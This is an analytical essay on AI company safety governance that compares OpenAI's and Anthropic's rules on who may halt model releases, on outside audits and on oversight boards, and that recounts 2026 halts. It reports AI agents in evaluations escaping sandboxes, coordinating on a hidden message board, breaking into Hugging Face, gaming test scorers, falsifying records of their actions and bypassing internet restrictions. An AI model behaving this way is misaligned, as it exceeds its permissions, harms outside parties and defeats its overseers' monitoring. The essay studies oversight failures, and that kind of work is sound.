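The committee's own power became clearer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions for not opposing the change. Under these conditions, the committee belongs to the Foundation's board and can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's thresholds would allow the release.

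This power is much stronger than the one in version 2. The committee can act without the full board and without proving that a model has crossed a threshold, which may be impossible when the tests are unreliable. The terms also require the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions.

The terms give an example of halting a release but are less explicit about halting training or internal use. This could matter in a case like the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI attributed in July 2026 partly to a pre-release model it was testing internally. The committee might well be able to stop such a test, because it can oversee how OpenAI develops models and require safeguards.

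Neither of OpenAI's frameworks requires every major release to go to the committee before launch. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would finish its own review and then discuss that review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. Finishing the review first is a sensible way to avoid discussing facts that are only partly established, but it gives management the first chance to decide which facts matter.

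OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also has a board, which oversees systemic risk under European law. OpenAI's governance framework doesn't specify whether that board could refuse a European launch that the parent company's chief executive had approved.

### Anthropic's officer, board and Trust

Anthropic's process centres on Risk Reports. Internal experts draft a report, colleagues criticise it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

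Anthropic's rules seem to require approval from both the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, which would let the officer block a plan by withholding her approval. But Anthropic doesn't say what happens if the two disagree, or who appoints and dismisses the officer. If the chief executive can replace her, he may be able to overcome her veto by doing so.

The officer has several jobs that could conflict. She proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives reports that the company has broken it. Anthropic partly addresses this by giving staff another executive to whom they can report violations, and by sending complaints about the officer to at least one board member. But an officer who has approved a doubtful release still interprets the rule she may have broken.

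Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive a Risk Report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. They must give their own approval only if the decision to proceed gives a major role to "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models pose similar risks.

The requirement is sensible, since the argument is convenient for any company that wants to proceed. OpenAI's framework also allows weaker safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without adequate ones. OpenAI would have to confirm the situation rigorously, announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival, but it wouldn't need the board's approval. The weak point in Anthropic's policy is that it doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk played a "major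 role".

The Trust's main power is over the board. It can appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. A board with that majority could dismiss the chief executive. This threat is powerful over months but poorly suited to stopping an imminent launch.

Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic has needed its approval to select the reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review can have a financial interest in Anthropic. These rules partly address the problem of a company choosing its own auditor, but the Trust has no stated role in selecting the firm for the yearly procedural review.

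Outside review may also come too late to influence a decision. Anthropic plans to send the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days, so comments could arrive 37 days after the board received a report that management had already approved. The policy doesn't suspend a release in the meantime. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and Trust consider the report.

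### How independent the overseers are

OpenAI's committee is more independent of the chief executive than its advisory group is. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in 2024, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The attorneys general's terms bar the chair from the company's board, though they let him attend its meetings. But they required only two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair, to be off that board within a year of the reorganisation.

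Most of the Foundation's directors could also be directors of the company they oversee. A director who supported a launch at the company might later have to decide at the Foundation whether to stop it. Shared directors do know the business better and may hear about problems sooner. The arrangement would be safer if a majority of the committee sat only on the Foundation's board.

Anthropic's trustees are further from the business. The company designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to insulate them from any financial interest in Anthropic, according to an excerpt in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. The company also wrote in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that provision survives Anthropic's planned share offering, investors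 could still use it to weaken the Trust.

A commenter on the same post doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice, but thought the board of a public benefit corporation could dismiss its chief executive for the public good and win in court if it had properly considered shareholders' interests. The board may therefore have strong legal power even if its members hesitate to use it.

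Both companies' overseers depend on management for most of what they know. OpenAI's committee can demand reports, but management writes them. Anthropic's staff write the Risk Reports and brief the Trust, which can then ask an outsider to check a report. Trustees can't ask about incidents they haven't heard of, so they also need employees to tell them. Anthropic shares the unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who might notice an omission. The company gives its board quarterly updates on reported violations of its policy, but the policy doesn't promise the Trust the same updates.

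The companies also differ in who can change the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes recommendations, and leadership decides. An OpenAI chief executive could therefore change an inconvenient threshold without asking the board first, although the board might reverse the change.

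### When a threshold requires a halt

OpenAI's framework has the stronger language. For a model at the Critical level, it requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this would let OpenAI end the halt by writing the specification. But the framework also requires safeguards during development, so OpenAI would have to put them in place too. Either way, OpenAI's leadership decides whether the company has done enough.

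Leadership also decides whether the model is at the Critical level. OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model has reached a threshold, but makes the final determination by "holistic judgment". This is reasonable because a fixed score can be wrong in either direction, but it means that a rule that looks automatic depends on two judgements by people who may want to release the model. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic complained that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

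Anthropic commits to delay in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could automate the company's AI research or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
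- **Competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model and can't show that the risk is contained. A rival with poor precautions may be four months behind, or perhaps ten. Neither of the situations in which the policy requires Anthropic to wait clearly applies, so it may go ahead. Uncertainty about rivals therefore favours going ahead, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

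The delay in the first situation can also end for a reason unrelated to safety. Anthropic would wait "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so the obligation would end if it believed a rival had caught up, even if the model were as dangerous as before.

Anthropic promises to "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, and its chief executive did announce one in November 2026, so the policy permits much more caution than it requires. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes another benefit of the new system: Risk Reports let Anthropic say publicly that the industry's risks are unacceptably high, even if the company itself proceeds. Such a statement would inform the public of the danger but would not require anyone to stop.

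### Use inside the company

OpenAI's framework covers important agents that only its staff use, but the safeguards it requires depend on the type of danger. A model rated High for cyberattacks needs protections against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. For a model rated High for self-improvement, the framework's specific guidelines require only security controls, even though such a model would do much of its work inside OpenAI.

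Anthropic's Risk Reports cover internal models whose risks significantly exceed those in earlier reports. If such a model enters use between reports, Anthropic will publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that it poses those greater risks. In the next report, Anthropic will also explain how it made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable. These disclosures help with accountability, but by then the model may have been writing code or training its successor for weeks.

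Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy advocacy group Encode, criticised Anthropic for writing a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. His criticism appears in a list quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around the company's oversight.

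### What the gradings can measure

In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

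The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has a broader index that also covers matters such as present harms and what companies disclose. An expert panel grades the companies, and in 2025 none received better than a C+ overall.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls on OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, and to assess the risks of internal use before a model is in broad use. It calls on Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. The institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executives.

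The recommendation on OpenAI would give an advisory group a veto. This would be a large formal change, but leadership could still choose the group's members each year and might appoint more agreeable ones. The veto would have little effect unless members served longer terms or the board committee appointed them.

Anyone can check a grading based on documents, and it treats companies alike. But it can reward a weak arrangement for being clearly worded. OpenAI states precisely who makes the final decision, so it would get full credit under a criterion that required only a named decision-maker. The institute learns more by asking about a body independent of executives.

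Gradings also go out of date. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all replaced the versions that METR compared in December 2025. A framework also can't show how often the Safety Advisory Group opposed a launch, how often leadership overruled it, or whether Anthropic's officer has ever refused her approval. The companies could report all three every year without revealing anything about their models. Readers would need to interpret the reports carefully, since a year without refusals might mean that every launch was sound or that nobody dared refuse.

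### Risk owners and internal audit

Some researchers think AI companies should copy the three lines model used by banks and other large firms. Managers who run an activity are responsible for controlling its risks. A separate risk team sets limits and challenges the managers. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board instead of the chief executive.

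In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Jonas Schuett argued that the third group, internal auditors, could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of risk, and give whistleblowers a place to report concerns. He also warned that internal audit adds friction, can be captured by senior management, and depends on people skilled enough to recognise bad practices.

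At Larkspur, an invented company, the head of cyber safety might own the risk of cyberattacks. She would be responsible for having the model tested with realistic tools, and she would still be responsible for a worrying result after raising it at a meeting. A risk team reporting to a different executive would challenge her conclusion, and the release officer would decide after considering both views. In April, an internal auditor would compare the test logs with the report given to the release officer. If the report left out the run with six successes, he would tell the board.

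OpenAI and Anthropic have some parts of the three lines model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group challenges the evidence, but it answers to the leadership that makes the decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both approves decisions and oversees the policy, roles the model would normally divide between two people. Anthropic also promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy, but doesn't say who will conduct them or whether the board will receive the results.

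Internal auditors are less independent than outside ones because the company employs them. But they are there all year, know the systems and don't have to negotiate for each file, so they could notice a problem months before an outside auditor who comes once a year. Their independence depends mostly on who can dismiss them and set their pay. If the chief executive can do either, they are in much the same position as the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

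## How halts were decided in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped costly work in 2026 because of what their models had done or might do. OpenAI's accounts of the Hugging Face attack show which staff saw the early warnings, what they decided, and when the work finally stopped, but give much less detail about who decided to restart it.

### Eight weeks of warnings

The attack arose from OpenAI's tests of how well its models could hack. The company ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from each other, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that governed only releases would not have covered that prototype.

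According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the first sighting was in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an unsanctioned message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. Agents had improvised the board inside a shared store of software.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Agents had gained administrator control of the software store the day before, but the responders seem not to have found this.

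Late on 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. The next day responders discovered the administrator-level break-in and took the store offline. They removed the exposed credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the system. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet with a new message board.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The team in May and the responders in June had both seen it. OpenAI had detected the problem twice, but the information did not reach the people who needed it, so the failure was more in escalation than in monitoring.

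OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The attack ended when Hugging Face cut off their access, a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI responded very differently to a new alert on 19 July. It began stopping the evaluations that day, apparently before anyone had connected them to Hugging Face. It made the connection on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models, but they found another copy from the family still in use and shut it down on 29 July. A company may need a good inventory of its models to carry out a decision to halt them.

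How slow OpenAI was depends on what counts as the first warning. The halt in July came about eight weeks after the sighting in May and 23 days after the June alert, but OpenAI acted within about a day of the alert on 19 July. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

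The on-call staff's response was partly defensible, because hacking tests produce alarming activity by design and they had traced the alert to a known test. But they should have been more worried that agents meant to work alone were communicating with each other.

### A rule that changes the default

After the attack, OpenAI changed what staff should do when they are unsure whether an alarm is real. Under the new rule, described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely violation of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June, when responders needed a reason to stop the run.

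To illustrate why the default matters, suppose that stopping a run costs $100,000 and letting a real break-in continue costs $20 million. Stopping is then cheaper whenever the chance of a real break-in is above 0.5%. A responder who is 95% sure that an alert is harmless should still stop the run, though most people that sure would feel comfortable carrying on. The responder also immediately sees the cost of stopping, in delayed work and annoyed colleagues, while much of the cost of a break-in may fall on another company.

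Two weeks before the agents breached Hugging Face, OpenAI staff received an alert and let the run continue. OpenAI claims that its new monitoring system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the page would have helped only if staff had responded to it differently than they did to the alert.

In the technical report, OpenAI also promises to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, including who may pause work and who approves restoring it, which suggests that those rights were unclear in July. It also plans severity levels that determine which findings staff must escalate, and tools that can stop evaluations company-wide. It is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page.

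### The August pause and the restart

OpenAI announced in its 18 August post on pacing that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Immediately after the attack, it had stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then reviewed those workloads one by one.

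OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and because of preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical cyber level. The second reason is important because OpenAI restricted work on Astra over what it might be able to do, without waiting for it to harm anyone.

OpenAI wrote that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring an activity added about 20% to the computing power it used. According to Forkast, Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said, "We are very far from everything running back to normal."

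OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the restart followed new safety and security requirements, and that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI did not say who judged the requirements met, or mention any outsider who had checked them.

The post gives some of the evidence behind OpenAI's confidence in Astra. Staff built a test modelled on the July attack, using the hardest hacking tasks and placing tempting but forbidden targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own model, and Astra may have recognised the test.

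OpenAI also wrote that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. According to the technical report, agents running on another model in Astra's family regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The September post leaves this out. OpenAI stresses that this model's post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour, differed from Astra's. That difference may well make Astra safer, but an outside reviewer could usefully have examined the claim before the restart.

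### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The incident seems to have done little immediate harm, but it exposed another weakness in how OpenAI stops work.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run was supposed to stop automatically but didn't, which led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they missed the deadline by about two hours. They may have delayed because they thought that if the run hadn't stopped automatically, no action was needed. An automatic stop can make people slower to intervene unless they know they must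 act when it fails.

OpenAI then abandoned the training of that model and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, which was much more than the incident seemed to require. Its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Once the first assumption failed, OpenAI could no longer rely on the argument. This is how a safety case should work, and it is the year's clearest example of a company halting work because a stated assumption proved false.

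There may have been other reasons for the timing. The pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents collected freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The incidents did not appear to have exposed non-public information, but OpenAI warned the agencies involved. Condon also noted that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down. Outsiders can't tell how much the failed assumption and the publicity each contributed to the decision.

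OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to complete more red-teaming before resuming. These conditions are much easier to check than a promise to wait until the company feels confident.

The table compares OpenAI's four halts. A dash marks a point that the accounts cited here do not give.

| | Software store shut down, 5 July | Hacking tests and research models stopped, from 19 July | Training paused, July to August | Training and tool use paused, September |
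|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | Late May | Late May, with a new alert on 19 July | The Hugging Face attack, then signs that Astra might be at the Critical level | Alert on 20 September |
| Time until the halt | Almost six weeks, but the same day as the 5 July alert | About eight weeks, but within about a day of the new alert | Some work stopped immediately; exact dates of the two-week pause not disclosed | About two and a half hours for the affected run, five days for the rest |
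| Who decided? | Responders, not named | Not named; executives received regular reports | Not disclosed | — |
| Rule invoked | — | — | The Preparedness Framework for Astra; none cited for the two-week pause | A safety case with a failed assumption |
| Who let work resume? | Not named; tests resumed on 7 July | Not named; OpenAI decides workload by workload | Not disclosed; the largest run resumed on 28 August | — |
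| Did an outsider check the conditions? | None reported | The security firm CrowdStrike advised on improvements; no outside approval reported | None reported | — |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee may have had a larger role than the table suggests. The technical report describes both bodies and mentions that the investigation and repairs were "subject to review" through the company's established safety governance. It doesn't specify whether either body approved a restart or could have refused one.

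### Six days of outside investigation

Soon after the attack became public, METR had already called on AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth, The Decoder reported. Ideally, it said, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it.

OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and published the results on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

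OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out limitations in the data, OpenAI invited the team back and provided a much broader set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300.

The investigators then checked that set for missing records by picking 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Without the return visits, the report would have relied on OpenAI's own selection of records.

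METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, though only in small experiments. Even at that scale, this should worry staff who rely on such records to decide whether to stop a run.

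METR reported serious limits to its investigation. The team could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems directly. There was too much material to read, so the investigators left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made mistakes and sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably, and METR could not rule out that the agents had lied.

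The scope was the most important limit for the question of who halts work. The agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, included the day when on-call staff let the run continue, but all seven agreed questions concerned the agents, the models or the test. The scope excluded the events in May and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The published report therefore contains no findings on why the June warning went no further or who let the tests resume on 7 July.

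OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR said it had disclosed every important redaction. It changed some of the emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI and acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

The team did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims, so almost everything publicly known about the warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI alone. The account is unflattering enough that what it includes is probably honest, but no outsider has confirmed that it is complete.

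### Anthropic's summer pause

Nolan (2026) reported in early September that Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test run by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Because the British institute ran the test of Mythos 5, a government body knew independently what had happened. Anthropic might have paused anyway, but it could not have kept the warning entirely to itself. At OpenAI, the people who saw the warnings in May and June all worked for the company, and the public learned of those warnings when the company chose to publish them.

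### Whether discretion worked

These cases give some support to people who think companies can be trusted to stop, and they count against the claim that commercial pressure always wins. OpenAI delayed its largest training run during intense competition, and in explaining its halts, it did not attribute any of them to a legal order or an auditor's demand. In September it stopped far more work than a few questions to a chatbot would seem to justify. Beaumont reported that it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month over security concerns. In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in general releases.

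However, the companies were more cautious about releases than about internal work. They delayed releases before customers could be harmed, but most of the internal halts came after agents had already broken out of their restrictions and, in July, after they had broken into another company. The restrictions on Astra are a partial exception because OpenAI based them partly on evidence about the model's abilities, but it introduced them while already dealing with the attack. This pattern fits frameworks written mainly to govern releases.

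The decisions to resume look weaker than the decisions to stop. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again by the next day. It restarted its largest run on 28 August under stricter requirements, and in September an agent in one of its training runs found another gap. Both incidents show that the company was too confident in its controls, but the second doesn't prove that restarting the largest run was a mistake, because OpenAI hasn't said that it happened in that run.

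An outside check might have helped more in July than in September. Before the tests resumed on 7 July, a reviewer could have asked what the agents had been doing in the software store and read the record of the June alert. The reviewer would then have learned about the message board, which the leaders handling the incident didn't know about. In September the problem was an obscure technical gap, and an outsider might easily have missed it too. A yearly audit probably wouldn't have helped in either case, because the decisions were made within days.

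A named decision-maker would not have been enough in June either, because someone did make a decision on 27 June and it was wrong. The on-call staff would have needed a rule requiring them to escalate evidence of unauthorised communication between agents to someone more senior, who might also have heard from the team that saw it in May.

It is harder to say how often discretion fails, because the public sees an unrepresentative sample of cases. People learn of a halt when the company announces it, and they usually learn of a missed warning only if something goes badly wrong later. Requests to stop that managers turned down without visible consequences don't appear in the public record. Sam Altman has promised to be as transparent as possible about incidents, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, but he said other companies would decide whether to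 disclose flaws that OpenAI's agents had found in their systems. This exception is reasonable because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers.

The public learned about the advice of 27 June because the agents later attacked a company that noticed the attack and disclosed it. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's own servers, the advice might have been recorded only in an internal log.

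## Why companies leave both parts out

Hiring an auditor costs money and exposes a company's secrets. Naming the person who may halt a release does neither and could take only an afternoon. Many of the usual explanations for weak safety frameworks therefore explain why companies leave out audits, but not why they don't say who may halt a release.

### Reasons that explain a missing audit

Secrecy and the small number of qualified auditors are obstacles, though they did not stop Anthropic from opening its systems to METR. Companies also have reasons for reluctance that get less attention, and Karnofsky (2026) gave several of them in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He works at Anthropic and led work on version 3.0 of its policy, so he was defending a document he had largely shaped.

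In that version, Anthropic promised outside review of its Risk Reports only when they covered extremely capable models and left out important information. Karnofsky explained that a reviewer sees highly sensitive material and has great credibility, because the company chose her and she has no stake in the result. If she is unreasonable, Anthropic can do little about it, because it can't easily argue in public about details it wants to keep private. Homewood and colleagues also list damage to a company's reputation among the drawbacks of a review.

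Anthropic wanted reviewers without even the appearance of a conflict of interest, and they were hard to find. Many Anthropic employees know people in AI safety socially, and employees' donations could become a major source of income for the non-profits that might review it. Karnofsky thought government agencies would probably not want to comment publicly on individual companies.

These are good reasons to choose a reviewer carefully and insist on a right of reply, but weaker reasons to delay a commitment. GovAI argued that Anthropic could do more to help suitable reviewers emerge, for instance by committing to work with them. Few people will train as auditors if no company has promised to hire any, so companies are partly responsible for the shortage.

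The lack of agreed standards is a problem for audits that test frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors design these tests differently, which makes the results hard to compare. Compliance reviews don't have this problem because they use a standard that the company has already written.

Frequent releases also make audits harder. Anthropic (2026) reported that more powerful models are available by the time studies of biological risk finish. A thorough audit before every launch may therefore be impossible, but an auditor could still check a year's release records.

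### Reasons that might explain a missing decision-maker

OpenAI and Anthropic both say who decides on a release, so other companies could too. The remaining explanations for leaving this information out are legal exposure, loss of discretion and competition.

Outsiders can more easily prove that a company broke a promise when the promise is precise. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several small lapses under its first policy, including a round of tests finished three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

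There is little public evidence that fear of lawsuits shapes these documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) avoids legal definitions of "catastrophic risk" and leaves the company's legal duties to separate documents. Anthropic may have done this to keep its voluntary promises out of court, but its stated reason, to keep the policy focused on the most serious risks, is also plausible. The policy does contain precise promises, such as publishing certain analyses within 30 days, so Anthropic seems willing to be precise when a promise is easy to keep.

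Executives may also want to keep control of launch dates, and competition gives a company a reason not to promise a halt. Both motives explain the lack of an independent person with a veto much better than the lack of a named decision-maker. A chief executive can name himself as the decision-maker, as OpenAI's framework in effect does, without giving up any control, and rivals gain nothing from learning who would order a halt.

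Companies may benefit from leaving it unclear who is responsible for a launch, because then nobody has to defend a bad one. This is a guess about their motives, and fast-growing companies may simply not have got round to writing down a rule about who decides.

### What a delay costs, and who pays

A named decision-maker may still release a dangerous model for reasons that make sense to the company. Suppose an invented company, Larkspur, could delay a finished model to do safety work. The delay would cost Larkspur $200 million and remove a 1% chance that the model causes $50 billion in harm. Larkspur would bear a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest.

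Society's expected loss from the release is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. Larkspur's own is 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. Even a careful, well-informed release officer who answers only for Larkspur would compare that $50 million with the $200 million cost of a delay and release the model, although a delay would leave society $300 million better off.

Larkspur gains from a delay only if the chance of disaster is above 4%, while society gains if it is above 0.4%. Between those two figures, the company's interests conflict with the public's. The table shows how different arrangements would change the decision.

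| Arrangement | Expected loss the decision-maker considers | Cost of delay she considers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur decides and bears a tenth of the harm | $50 million | $200 million | Release |
| Larkspur is liable for half the harm | $250 million | $200 million | Delay |
| Larkspur is liable for all of it but has only $15 billion to lose | $150 million | $200 million | Release |
| An outsider who answers to the public has a veto | $500 million | $200 million | Delay |
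| Rivals halt too, and $160 million of the cost was business lost to them | $50 million | $40 million | Delay |

Liability works here if Larkspur must pay for more than 40% of the harm and has the money to do so. It works badly for the largest disasters because they could bankrupt any company.

An outsider with a veto may be too cautious, because people would blame her for a disaster but might hardly notice if a useful product arrived late. If a release had a 0.1% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster, society's expected loss would be $50 million, and a delay costing $200 million would cost more than it saved.

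A shared halt can make waiting worthwhile even for a selfish company. If Larkspur halts alone, its customers may move to a rival whose model is just as dangerous, so the delay may prevent little or no harm.

This argument depends on the 1% risk, which nobody can measure. If the risk were 0.3%, society's expected loss would be $150 million and releasing the model would be the right decision. Larkspur's officer could honestly believe 0.3% and a critic 1%, and no test would show who was right. The loss from delay is also uncertain. Users lose something when they have to wait for a useful model, but sales that move to a rival are not a loss to society.

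Karnofsky gives an example of this uncertainty. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its model posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this the "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it. He fears that a company that paused there would seem to be raising a false alarm.

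Uncertainty can also leave a company with little reason to learn more. Suppose the 1% is the average of two equally likely possibilities, 0.1% and 1.9%, and a better test would show which is right. Larkspur's expected loss would then be either $5 million or $95 million. It would release the model either way, so the test is worth nothing to it.

Society would want a release in the first case, at an expected loss of $50 million, and a delay in the second, at a cost of $200 million. The average is $125 million, compared with $200 million for delaying without the test, so the test is worth up to $75 million to society. The same reasoning applies to an audit that might uncover a risk the company would accept anyway. This may be a better explanation for missing audits than their price.

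### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

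Anthropic's framework always had an exception, but in 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe. GovAI explains that Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version, so that it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

Version 3.0 removed the pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had but turned many of its stricter requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start with strict requirements and could relax them if its rivals were careless, whereas it now starts with looser ones and tightens them if its rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. In place of the pledge, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of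 safety goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

Anthropic's main argument against halting alone was that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

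Karnofsky gave another reason. Anthropic's staff knew that declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could force a pause that would badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. This is first-hand evidence of the conflict of interest in a company judging its own results. Anthropic reduced the pressure by removing the requirement to pause. Having an outsider make the judgement would have dealt with the conflict more directly.

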